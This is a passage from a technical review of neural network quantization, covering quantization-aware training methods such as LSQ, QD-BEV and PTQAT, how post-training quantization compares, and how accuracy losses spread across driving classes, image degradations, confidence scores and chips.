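The loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, then includes the effect of rounding. Training normally reduces the loss by adjusting each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. But rounding is a staircase function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The exact gradient would therefore be zero for almost every weight, and the network would learn nothing.

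The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating rounding as if it had a slope of 1:

∂L/∂w ≈ ∂L/∂ŵ if w lies within the quantization range, and 0 otherwise

Here w is the original weight and ŵ the rounded one. Suppose w is 0.34 and the quantization step is 0.1, so the layer uses 0.3. With an input of 2, it outputs 0.6 when the correct output is 0.8. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is −0.2 with respect to the output and −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 with respect to the rounded weight. The estimator passes −0.4 on to the original weight. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weight rises by 0.008 to 0.348, which still rounds to 0.3. The next update is therefore the same and raises the weight to 0.356, which rounds to 0.4 and gives the correct output.

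The software has to keep the original weights in full precision for this to work. If it stored only the rounded 0.3, each update of 0.008 would vanish at the next rounding.

The estimator can also prevent a weight from settling. If the correct output were 0.7, neither level would produce it. The gradient would push the weight up whenever it was below 0.35 and down whenever it was above, so the rounded weight would keep jumping between 0.3 and 0.4. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this oscillation as a problem of very low precision, where the jumps are large. For the same range, a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit one. Some methods damp the oscillation or freeze those weights.

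### Learning the step size

In the example, the step stayed at 0.1. Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Step Size Quantization*, proposed training the step s of each layer along with the weights. Their method, LSQ, uses the gradient

∂x̂/∂s ≈ round(x/s) − x/s

for values within the range. For a value clipped at either end, the gradient is the integer at that end.

For the weight of 0.34, the formula gives 3 − 3.4 = −0.4. Multiplying by the loss gradient of −0.4 gives +0.16, so training makes the step smaller. With a step of 0.097, the weight is 3.505 steps, which rounds to 4 steps, or 0.388, close to the 0.4 that the layer needs. If a 4-bit weight is clipped at the top level, 7, but should be larger, its gradient makes the step larger instead. Training balances these effects to reduce the network's loss.

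Thousands of values share each step size, so their gradients add up. In proportion to their magnitudes, the step sizes initially received updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than the weights did. LSQ therefore divides the step size's gradient by √(N · Q), where N is the number of values and Q is the highest integer. Without this correction, a 2-bit ResNet-18 did not converge at the normal learning rate, and its best result at a lower rate was 3.4 points worse.

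In a 2-bit ResNet-18, the learned steps differed from those that minimize squared rounding and clipping error by an average of 28% for weights and 63% for activations. This fits DetPTQ's finding that the range with the least squared error was often not the best for detection.

After quantization-aware training (QAT), ResNet-50 reached 76.7% accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations (8-bit in the first and last layers), compared with 76.9% in floating point. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 71.1%, perhaps because QAT added 90 epochs of training. At 2 bits, ResNet-50 still reached 73.7%, but SqueezeNext, a compact classifier, fell from 67.3% to 53.3%.

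### Using the original network as a teacher

A form of knowledge distillation can train the quantized network to reproduce the original full-precision network's outputs as well as the labels. A label contains only the correct class, such as "truck", while the original network's outputs also include the probabilities it assigned to other classes, such as "bus".

Esser and colleagues gave the two goals equal weight. This raised a 3-bit ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 76.9%, the same as in floating point, but left the 8-bit version at 76.8%. A full-precision network trained from scratch with the same teacher did no better than one trained alone, so the teacher seems to help specifically with low precision. (Distillation can also produce a smaller floating-point network for later PTQ, as in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*.)

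### Q-YOLOP: segmentation recovers, detection only partly

In *Q-YOLOP*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied QAT to a camera network that detects road users, marks the drivable area and classifies lane lines. They trained it for 600 epochs in floating point, then for 20 epochs with simulated 8-bit quantization. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for detection and mIoU for the other two tasks, all in percent.

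| Version | Detection | Drivable area | Lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 58.2 | 84.2 | 39.7 |
| INT8, PTQ | 55.7 | 28.5 | 24.8 |
| INT8, QAT | 56.9 | 85.2 | 40.2 |

QAT brought both segmentation tasks slightly above their original scores but recovered only about half of the loss in detection.

The accuracy loss after PTQ looks more like the result of a fault in how the model was quantized than a limit of 8-bit arithmetic. All three tasks use the same backbone, and detection lost only 2.5 points, so most of the loss probably arose in the segmentation heads. A single badly chosen quantization range could have caused it. Better calibration, or FP16 for those heads, might have recovered much of the loss without training, but Chang and colleagues tested neither and do not describe their PTQ method.

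Some of the benefit may also be unrelated to rounding. On a competition's public test set, detection rose from 54.0 mAP for the floating-point network to 62.2 after QAT. Learning to tolerate rounding can't explain this 8.2-point gain, so the additional epochs, or some other difference between the two versions, must have improved the detector itself.

### QD-BEV: training in stages

*QD-BEV* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) quantized three sizes of the bird's-eye-view detector BEVFormer. The table shows their mAP on nuScenes. W4A6 means 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations.

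| Version | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 25.2 | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| PTQ, W8A8 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| PTQ, W6A6 | 20.3 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| PTQ, W4A6 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| QAT, all parts at once, W4A6 | 21.6 | 30.3 | 7.1 |
| QAT in stages, W4A6 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| QAT in stages with a teacher, W4A6 | 25.5 | 37.4 | 40.6 |

Ordinary QAT did not improve the Base model, whose training became unstable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that quantizing everything at once disturbed the network too much for it to recover. They therefore quantized the backbone, the neck (which combines the backbone's features), the encoder that builds the map, and the decoder that finds the objects in turn, training the network after each step. With the same number of epochs, this raised Base's mAP from 7.1 to 37.6.

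A later result suggests that the settings also contributed to the failure. In *PTQAT*, Wang and colleagues quantized all of a BEVFormer's weights to 4 bits at once, and the model reached 38.0 mAP after one epoch of ordinary QAT. They left the activations in floating point, trained the step sizes and used a tenth of the original learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used 6-bit activations and kept BEVFormer's original learning rate. Any of these differences could explain why only one network recovered.

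QD-BEV compares the quantized network's features with those of the original network, its teacher, in both the camera images and the bird's-eye-view map. The cameras' positions determine which map cells each camera sees. For each cell, QD-BEV multiplies the error in the map features by the error in the features from the cameras that see it, and training reduces the sum of these products. A cell therefore counts most when the quantized network differs from the original in both places. On Tiny, accuracy rose steadily over the last 20 epochs with the teacher but only fluctuated without it, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

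### When a less accurate network scores higher

Detection tests usually compare a network's output with the scene when the cameras recorded it, however long the computation took. Streaming average precision (sAP) instead compares the output with the scene when the output becomes available. BEVFormer-Base takes 540 milliseconds on a V100 GPU. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time, so a predicted position that was correct when the cameras recorded the scene is now wrong by more than 4 metres, the largest distance at which nuScenes counts a prediction as a match.

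| Version | Tiny, sAP | Small, sAP | Base, sAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 22.8 | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| PTQ, W8A8 | 23.0 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| QD-BEV, W4A6 | 25.1 | 35.0 | 33.7 |

In floating point, Base was the most accurate of the three in the usual test and the worst in the streaming test. Quantizing it to 8 bits lowered its mAP by 3.2 points but more than doubled its streaming score. PTQ alone provided 15.4 of the 20.1 points that QD-BEV gained, so even a crude conversion can be better than none for a network this slow.

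The size of the gain is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues don't report latencies for the quantized networks or name the hardware they assumed. Ordinary integer hardware has no 6-bit arithmetic, so a car's chip would probably run the 6-bit activations as 8-bit ones. The comparison also omits an FP16 version, which would have been faster than FP32 too. Tiny gained only 0.2 points from PTQ, so the gain mostly applies to networks that are far too slow before quantization.

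### PTQAT: training only some of the layers

Wang and colleagues tried to make QAT cheaper by training only part of the network. Their method, PTQAT, works as follows:

1. The software rounds each layer's weights to 4 bits.
2. It feeds the same full-precision inputs to the original and the rounded layer, and measures the mean squared difference between their outputs.
3. It selects the layers in which this difference is below 0.01.
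4. It trains the selected layers for one epoch with the straight-through estimator and learned step sizes. The weights of the other layers stay as PTQ left them.

The table shows mAP on nuScenes for four camera detectors with 4-bit weights and floating-point activations, and the training time on one A100 GPU.

| Detector | Floating point | PTQ | QAT | PTQAT | Weights trained, QAT / PTQAT | Hours, QAT / PTQAT |
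|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 26.3 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 27.9 | 44.3 / 31.1 million | 0.7 / 0.6 |
| BEVDepth4D | 40.8 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 76.6 / 26.8 million | 9.9 / 9.0 |
| BEVFormer | 41.6 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 69.0 / 18.7 million | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| SparseBEV | 45.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 / 32.7 million | 4.3 / 3.8 |

PTQAT beat full QAT by 0.3 to 1.0 points on all four detectors, and by 0.2 to 2.0 points of mIoU on segmentation and occupancy prediction. BEVDet scored higher after quantization than before, which again suggests that extra training helped the network in ways unrelated to rounding.

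PTQAT saves little training time. On BEVFormer, it trained 73% fewer weights but took only 6% less time, and the largest saving on any detector was 12%. Each training step still runs the whole network forwards and passes gradients back through frozen layers to reach the trained layers before them.

It seems strange to train the layers that rounding affects least. Wang and colleagues explain that a small error in step 2 only shows that a layer works well with perfect inputs. In the quantized network, its inputs carry errors from earlier layers, and training teaches it to compensate for them. They tested the choice of layers on BEVDepth4D, with the same number of trained layers in the last three rows:

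| Layers trained | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.7 | 51.3 |
| Smallest output error | 40.0 | 51.6 |
| Random | 39.3 | 51.3 |
| Largest output error | 39.3 | 51.1 |

These results support the explanation only weakly. If layers with large errors were the wrong ones to train, choosing them should give clearly worse results than choosing layers at random, but the two methods gave the same mAP and differed by 0.2 in NDS. All the results in the table come from one detector and fall within 0.7 points of mAP, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

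Step 2 also doesn't test the explanation, because giving both versions of a layer error-free inputs can't show which layers suffer most from earlier errors. The fixed threshold of 0.01 favours layers with small outputs, whether or not they compensate well. A better test would feed each layer the outputs of the quantized layers before it and select for training the layers whose own outputs change most. Until someone runs that test, the PTQAT results support leaving many layers untrained more strongly than they support Step 2's way of choosing them.

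Wang and colleagues also used NVIDIA's TensorRT to build an 8-bit version of BEVDepth4D with quantized activations. The detector scored 40.8 mAP in FP16, 32.4 in 8-bit with NVIDIA's PTQ and 38.0 in 8-bit with PTQAT. It therefore lost 2.8 points with PTQAT, compared with 0.8 points when it had 4-bit weights and floating-point activations. For this detector, quantizing activations to 8 bits seems to reduce accuracy more than quantizing weights to 4 bits.

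### How much of the gap is due to weak PTQ?

None of these three driving studies compares QAT with the strongest PTQ methods. QD-BEV's main comparison uses equalization and bias correction, a 2019 method designed for 8 bits. PTQAT's 4-bit baseline uses min-max ranges and rounding to nearest, without a correction such as AdaRound. The large gaps in these tables therefore show how much QAT improves on basic PTQ.

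At 8 bits, good PTQ often comes close to QAT. LiDAR-PTQ matched it on both versions of CenterPoint. On the Jetson's accelerator, a classifier with hand-set ranges came within one percentage point of QAT, and *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* reports that setting the ranges takes minutes. Some classifiers may also need QAT less than it seems. NVIDIA's *Achieving FP32 Accuracy for INT8 Inference Using Quantization Aware Training* lists EfficientNet-B0 as a network that requires QAT, because PTQ cut its accuracy from 77.4% to 33.9% and QAT restored it to 76.8%. But Pandey and colleagues brought an EfficientNet-B0 to 74.28% with mixed precision and no training, about 2.5 points below NVIDIA's QAT result.

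The gap can still be substantial at 8 bits if the chip has no floating-point arithmetic. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, converted every operation of the detector LW-DETR to integers, including softmax, GELU and layer normalization. They first replaced a few operations that can't be done in integer arithmetic. The table shows mAP on COCO, with the floating-point scores measured after those replacements.

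| Version | Tiny | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted network, floating point | 42.0 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| PTQ, existing integer functions | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| PTQ, improved integer functions | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| QAT, improved integer functions | 37.9 | 43.7 | 47.1 |

Better versions of softmax and GELU, together with separate scales for features from different layers, recovered 36 to 40 points. Training then added 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the networks still scored 2.7 to 4.1 points below their floating-point versions. The PTQ versions kept their original weights, so adaptive rounding might have narrowed the remaining gap.

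Below 8 bits, QAT preserves more accuracy than even strong PTQ, though the gap is smaller than the driving studies suggest. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) reports that with 4-bit weights and activations, ResNet-18 lost 1.9 points and ResNet-50 lost 1.8 under QDrop, a PTQ method. Under LSQ, a QAT method, ResNet-18 gained 0.6 points and ResNet-50 lost 0.2. At 2 bits, ResNet-18 lost 18.2 points with QDrop and 2.9 with LSQ. The comparison is approximate because the original networks differ slightly. A middle course is to tune the floating-point network briefly before applying QDrop, which reduced the 4-bit loss on ResNet-18 from 1.9 to 1.2 points.

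Song and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider range of networks. They consider 8-bit QAT largely mature and 4-bit QAT practical, though with problems that depend on the architecture. At 2 bits, even QAT loses a lot of accuracy, for example 7.8 points on the vision transformer DeiT-S.

### What training costs

| | PTQ | QAT |
|---|---|---|
| Data | from none to a few thousand unlabelled inputs | usually the labelled training set |
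| Computing time | seconds to a few GPU-hours | under an hour to several GPU-days |
| Main settings | calibration rule and images, sometimes a short optimization | learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, order of quantization |
| Suitable precision | 8 bits, and 4 on some networks with weight correction | 8 and 4 bits, sometimes 3 |

QAT normally uses the same loss function as the original training and ideally the same data, according to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), a paper on language models. PTQ can work with far less data, such as the 32 images that Yu and colleagues used for PETR.

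NVIDIA recommends calibrating the network first, then training for about 10% of the original schedule only if the accuracy is unsatisfactory. Actual schedules vary widely. Esser and colleagues trained 8-bit classifiers for one epoch and lower-precision ones for 90. Le and colleagues used 15 epochs on four A100 GPUs. QD-BEV's training on BEVFormer-Tiny took 80 epochs, more than three times BEVFormer's usual 24. For CenterPoint-Pillar, QAT took 34 times as many GPU-hours as LiDAR-PTQ.

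QAT may also take several attempts, because the original training settings don't always suit the quantized network. Esser and colleagues found that a 2-bit ResNet-18 did best when weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, was cut to a quarter of its usual value. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The learning rate usually has to be lower too, since the weights are already close to a good solution. Chang and colleagues started QAT at a tenth of the previous stage's rate.

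QAT can also produce a slower network, which may become apparent only when it runs on the chip. QAT software marks each change of precision with a pair of conversion operations, which TensorRT then tries to merge with the neighbouring layers. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) describes an EfficientNet-B0 for which this merging failed. QAT raised the accuracy of the INT8 network from 84.75% to 88.95%, but it was still less accurate and slower than the FP16 version. With a newer version of TensorRT on a data-centre GPU, it took 1.66 times as long as FP16.

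PTQ can run into the same problem if it uses explicit conversion operations, and TensorRT 10 has deprecated the older method that didn't use them. According to NVIDIA, TensorRT has to follow the marked precision changes even where another format would be faster. In Wang and colleagues' test of BEVDepth4D, the PTQAT version ran at 31 frames per second, compared with 35 for NVIDIA's PTQ and 18 for FP16. PTQAT therefore kept most of the speed gain over FP16, and its extra 5.6 points of mAP probably justified losing four frames per second.

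## Which road users and conditions bear the loss?

mAP is an average over classes, so a small fall can hide a large one. Suppose a detector has ten classes, as in the driving dataset BDD100K. After quantization, its average precision for motorcycles falls from 44 to 29.5, while each of the other nine classes gains 0.5. The losses and gains add up to −10 points, so mAP falls by one. An engineer who saw only that figure would probably accept the network, although it has lost a third of its score on motorcycles.

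Counting objects instead of averaging over classes would hide losses on rare classes even more. A network that missed every motorcycle in BDD100K but nothing else would miss less than 0.4% of the labelled cars, pedestrians, bicycles, riders and motorcycles combined.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

*Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* compares three detectors trained on BDD100K: YOLOv8-L, with 43.7 million parameters, and two versions of YOLOv8-S, with 11.2 million each. One YOLOv8-S was trained directly on the labels and the other with YOLOv8-L as its teacher. The researchers converted all three detectors to INT8 with TensorRT. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, precision and recall.

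| Detector | mAP, FP32 | mAP, INT8 | Precision, FP32 | Precision, INT8 | Recall, FP32 | Recall, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 0.595 | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.546 | 0.554 | 0.416 |
| YOLOv8-S, direct | 0.533 | 0.502 | 0.633 | 0.653 | 0.480 | 0.421 |
| YOLOv8-S, distilled | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.483 | 0.423 |

YOLOv8-L was the most accurate detector in FP32 but the least accurate in INT8, where it lost 23% of its mAP. The distilled YOLOv8-S lost 5.6% and the directly trained one lost 5.8%, a difference of 0.001 mAP, so distillation was not what protected the small detectors. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that distillation makes a detector robust to quantization and is a requirement for detecting vulnerable road users on such hardware.

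They attribute YOLOv8-L's collapse to the wider weight distributions of large networks, but they don't report the distributions. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, found the opposite pattern when they tested YOLO12 with the same conversion software. The smallest version lost 18% of its mAP in INT8, while the two largest lost 5% and 6%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse, and a badly chosen activation range may have caused it. FP16 would probably have prevented it, since none of the YOLO12 detectors lost more than 0.0004 mAP in that format.

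Distillation did raise precision. For every 1,000 real objects, the two small INT8 detectors each find about 420, but the distilled one reports roughly 140 false objects and the other roughly 220. These counts are approximate because precision and recall are averages over classes. The distilled detector already had this advantage in FP32 and kept it after quantization. But when the researchers gave the labels full weight in training instead of half, INT8 precision was 0.653, the same as without a teacher.

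Recall matters more than precision for people outside the car, because a missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. The small detectors lost 12% of their recall, about twice their relative loss in mAP, and YOLOv8-L lost 25%. Engineers might recover some of this recall by lowering the confidence threshold. In both small detectors, precision rose as recall fell, as happens when confidences drop and the threshold stays the same.

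The paper gives separate results for vulnerable road users only for the FP32 models. YOLOv8-L scored 0.685 mAP on pedestrians, 0.522 on cyclists and 0.503 on motorcyclists, and both small detectors scored about 0.61, 0.45 and 0.44. The INT8 results are averages over all ten classes. The directly trained YOLOv8-S lost 3.1 points on average, which could mean 3.1 points in every class or 31 points in one and none in the others. The study therefore can't show whether quantization reduces accuracy more for cyclists than for cars. The researchers leave an analysis by lighting, weather and object size to future work.

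### Object size and single classes

Studies differ on whether accuracy falls most on small or large objects. DETR lost most of its score on small objects, and CenterPoint lost more on distant vehicles than on near ones. But when Yuan and colleagues quantized the detector YOLOv5 with 50 different calibration sets, accuracy fell much more on large objects than on small or medium ones.

This disagreement may partly come from how the studies measure loss. If the score for large objects falls from 50 to 45 and the score for small objects falls from 20 to 17, large objects lose more points but small objects lose a larger share of their score. Yuan and colleagues compared points, while the DETR figures are shares. The difference in measures can't explain the CenterPoint result, because distant vehicles lost more by either measure. There seems to be no general rule, so engineers have to break down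 each network's results by size and distance.

Losses can also differ sharply between classes. Yuan and colleagues quantized ResNet-44, a small classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10. Going from 6 to 4 bits lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.3%. One class fell from 92.0% to 77.4%, while another rose from 86.4% to 88.3%. With min-max ranges, the 4-bit average was 62.6%, and the same two classes scored 27.3% and 88.2%. The second class may have held up because the quantized network predicted it too often, which doesn't lower that class's accuracy because the measure counts only images of that class.

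Correcting the weights doesn't help every class either. AdaRound raised the average accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-20 from 88.0% to 89.8%, but accuracy on one class fell from 94.2% to 91.3%.

The pedestrian class includes people from many demographic groups. *You Never Know* (2024) reports tests of quantized versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on photographs of people from different groups. Quantization generally preserved accuracy, but the differences between groups changed slightly and in no consistent direction. CLIP doesn't detect pedestrians, so these results can't predict how quantization would affect a detector, but they are a reason to test one on different groups of people.

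### Noise, blur and compression

Karimov and colleagues tested five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO photographs that they had artificially degraded. Noise reduced accuracy the most, even without quantization. With medium noise, the smallest detector lost 59% of its mAP in FP32 and 61% in INT8. Medium blur reduced the detectors' mAP by 11% to 15%, while low contrast and heavy JPEG compression usually reduced it by less than 2%.

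The table shows how many mAP points lower the INT8 version scored than the FP32 version on the same images. These differences are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Clean | Medium blur | Light noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO12n (smallest) | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| YOLO12s | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| YOLO12m | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| YOLO12l | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
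| YOLO12x (largest) | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that INT8 detectors are consistently more sensitive to noise than FP32 ones, because they lose a larger share of their clean score. The result is less consistent in mAP points, where light noise widened the gap between INT8 and FP32 for four of the five detectors, but medium noise widened it for only two. The gap can also shrink because little accuracy is left to lose. In medium noise, even the FP32 YOLO12n scored only about 16 mAP.

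They also calibrated the detectors on 1,000 images, half of them degraded, instead of 1,000 clean ones. This made almost no difference for most of the detectors. For the three middle sizes, mAP on clean images was identical to four decimal places. Either both sets led to nearly the same scales, or the software reused a saved calibration file, and comparing the scales would show which.

The largest detector seemed to benefit from calibration on the mixed set. In medium noise, its relative loss fell from 34.7% to 28.1%, which means its mAP rose from about 34.0 to 36.2. But its mAP on clean images fell from 52.0 to 50.3. With blur, light noise and a mixture of degradations, the two versions scored within 0.1 points of each other. Their relative losses differ there only because the version calibrated on the mixed set had a lower clean score.

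*CrowdCC* reports a broader test, with 26 networks that count people, 23 kinds of degradation and four datasets. It measured how much the counting error grew compared with clean images. Compared with FP32, FP16 changed this growth by a median of 0.04 percentage points and INT8 by 1.91. INT8 made the networks less sensitive to degradation in 60 comparisons and more sensitive in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance. The changes were largest for distant defocus and noise, at about 6 points each, followed by haze and video compression at about 4.

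Although INT8 had no consistent effect, it could change which network was best. On one dataset, CCTrans-Full had the lowest error on degraded images in FP32, at 63.8 people per image, but its error rose to 67.8 in INT8. STEERER-HRNet's error barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.9, which made it the better of the two in INT8. Engineers should compare networks in the format that the car will use, on both clean and degraded images. The degraded images should include real rain and darkness, because both studies used mostly artificial degradations.

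### Recti-Q: when clean images hide the loss

A network quantized below 8 bits can lose little accuracy on clean images but much more on degraded ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) quantized the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits and left the activations in floating point. The accuracy of the vision transformer DeiT-S fell from 79.85% to 78.94% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table shows its accuracy on four of the most harmful degradations, at the highest of five severity levels.

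| Degradation | Floating point | 4-bit weights | With Recti-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 39.46 | 33.84 | 36.52 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18 | 28.88 | 29.30 |
| Shot noise | 30.36 | 26.30 | 26.67 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82 | 28.92 | 29.19 |

The contrast corruption increased the loss from 0.91 to 5.62 points. At 3 bits, accuracy on clean images was still 73.61%, but the average over the four degradations fell from 34.0% to 12.1%. A change of image style had a similar effect. In a test on drawings and paintings, a 4-bit DeiT-S trained without sketches lost 4.02 points on sketches and none on the styles in its training data.

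A likely reason is that degraded images leave the highest class scores closer together. The same rounding error then changes more answers.

The Recti-Q method leaves the quantized network as it is and adds a small correction to its last layer. That layer normally multiplies the features u by the weights W_q to get the class scores. With the correction, the scores are

z = W_q u + (α/r) B A u

The matrix A reduces the features to r numbers, and B turns these into one correction per class, scaled by the constant α. B starts at zero, so the network's outputs don't change until training begins. Training adjusts only A and B, using 5% of ImageNet's clean training images, and the original network can serve as a teacher. For DeiT-S, the addition takes 0.34 megabytes, compared with 26.16 for the quantized network.

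The correction recovered almost half of the loss under the contrast corruption but less than a tenth under each kind of noise. Some of this recovery may have nothing to do with quantization. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, which shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes, about what quantizing its last layer would save. Its accuracy under impulse noise barely changed, from 19.83% to 19.68%, but adding the correction raised it to 27.04%. The correction must therefore have made the network itself more tolerant of noise. Adding it to an unquantized DeiT-S would show how much of that network's recovery has the same cause.

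All of this evidence comes from classifiers with 4-bit weights. It doesn't show that an 8-bit detector has the same hidden weakness, but testing one on degraded images would be easy.

### Networks trained to fail

Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, asked how much two similar networks could differ after quantization. They made two copies of a classifier for 37 breeds of cats and dogs and trained both to reproduce the original's answers in full precision. They also trained one copy to keep its answers when quantized and the other to change them.

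For each image, a small helper network set the number of bits for each layer's activations. The total was fixed, so the second copy couldn't fail simply because it used fewer bits. Frank and Ardis trained a separate helper along with each copy.

The two ResNet-18 copies scored 88.17% and 88.09% in full precision. After quantization, the first lost 0.22 points and the second lost 24.39. Across three architectures and several bit budgets, 22 of 27 attempts to build a fragile network produced a loss of at least 11 points, though some of these networks were already less accurate in full precision.

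The fragile ResNet-18 failed mainly with the bit allocation it was trained with. It scored 63.70% with that allocation, 82.50% with a random one and 87.08% with the one learned for the robust copy. A test with a different bit allocation could therefore have missed the weakness.

These networks failed because Frank and Ardis trained them to fail. The experiment proves that good accuracy in full precision doesn't guarantee good accuracy after quantization, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces networks with this problem. The method also changes the number of bits from image to image, whereas most cars use 8 bits for every image. The result is most relevant to a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it can't fully trust, which is the situation Frank and Ardis had in mind.

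### Counting flips

A flip is an input on which the original and quantized networks give different answers. Accuracy hides flips because gains cancel losses. Suppose quantization has this effect on a classifier tested on 10,000 images:

| Original answer | Quantized answer | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 300 |
| Wrong | Correct | 250 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 200 |

A quantized network's accuracy can fall by only half a point even though 750 of its answers have changed. Each changed answer goes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, credit these three categories to Okuno and colleagues, who argued that a compressed network should give the same predictions as its original. Changes of the third kind never affect accuracy, but they can matter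 in a car. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian before quantization and for a traffic sign afterwards, the planner no longer treats the object as something that may move.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that a quantized language model for program repair could fix about as many bugs as the original, but a largely different set of them. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of problems both versions solved by the number at least one solved, then dividing the result by the highest value possible given how many each version solved.

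The same measure would work for detectors. The directly trained YOLOv8-S found about 480 of every 1,000 objects in FP32 and 421 in INT8. If the INT8 version found no objects that the FP32 version had missed, it lost 59 and the measure is 1. If it lost 100 and found 41 that the FP32 version had missed, the measure is 0.83. Recall is the same in both cases, but in the second the INT8 version misses many more of the objects that the FP32 version found.

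Quantization most often changes a network's answer where the original network was least confident. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) lowered the weight precision of several classifiers from 8 bits to 4 and recorded which answers changed. At first, most changes were in low-confidence answers, because a small error is enough to alter a close decision. Many of these answers were already wrong, so accuracy fell much less than the number of changes would suggest. Confident answers began to change only at lower precision, and accuracy then fell faster.

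The cases in which a driving network is uncertain often involve road users who are distant, partly hidden or poorly lit. Quantization probably flips predictions most often in these cases, and a test set of mostly easy objects would contain few of them.

### Confidence after quantization

Driving software often uses a detection's confidence as well as its class and position. Confidence is reliable if, for example, 70% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Researchers call this calibration, a term also used for the separate task of choosing number ranges for quantization. Image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this helps them keep their accuracy after quantization, because correct predictions get a wider margin and the ones that rounding easily changes are more often wrong already. Training a network to give more reliable confidences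 could therefore make it more sensitive to rounding, though Xia and colleagues didn't test such training.

Quantization can also damage confidence scores without much effect on accuracy. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1% to 2% of its accuracy in INT8, but its AUC, which measures how often a positive example scores above a negative one, fell by 8%. The test set had only 704 images, so these figures are imprecise. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* reports a better outcome after quantization-aware training. The precision-recall curves were almost the same before and after, and the model gave each of its two answers about as often.

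Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidences, divides all raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that this made the confidences of quantized language models more reliable. The scaling couldn't reverse any flips, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the highest score highest.

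In a detector that compares each confidence with a fixed threshold, temperature scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. The distant pedestrian in the earlier example had a raw score of −0.90 after quantization, which gave a confidence just below the threshold of 0.30. With T = 1.1, the confidence rises just above 0.30 and the pedestrian is detected again, but every false detection with a raw score between −0.93 and −0.85 also passes the threshold. If quantization has pushed a real pedestrian's score below those of many false detections, no temperature or threshold can recover the pedestrian without also admitting those false detections.

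## Does a quantized network behave the same on every chip?

Moving a quantized network to another chip can change some of its answers, even if the weights and scales stay the same. Shin tested the classifier ResNet-50 on devices with different integer kernels, the low-level routines that multiply, add and rescale integers, and found that the devices disagreed on about 4% of images.

### One file on several devices

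Vendors' tools normally choose their own scales, so when two chips give different results, the cause may be the scales, the arithmetic or both. Shin isolated the arithmetic by storing one set of scales in the model file. Shin ran this file on four processors with ONNX Runtime and used NVIDIA's TensorRT to build a version of it for a Jetson Orin's GPU. The table shows how many of 1,000 images were given the same class by two devices.

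| Devices compared | Same kernel | FP32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | no | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | no | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | no | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson Orin GPU and Jetson Orin processor | no | 1,000 | 961 |

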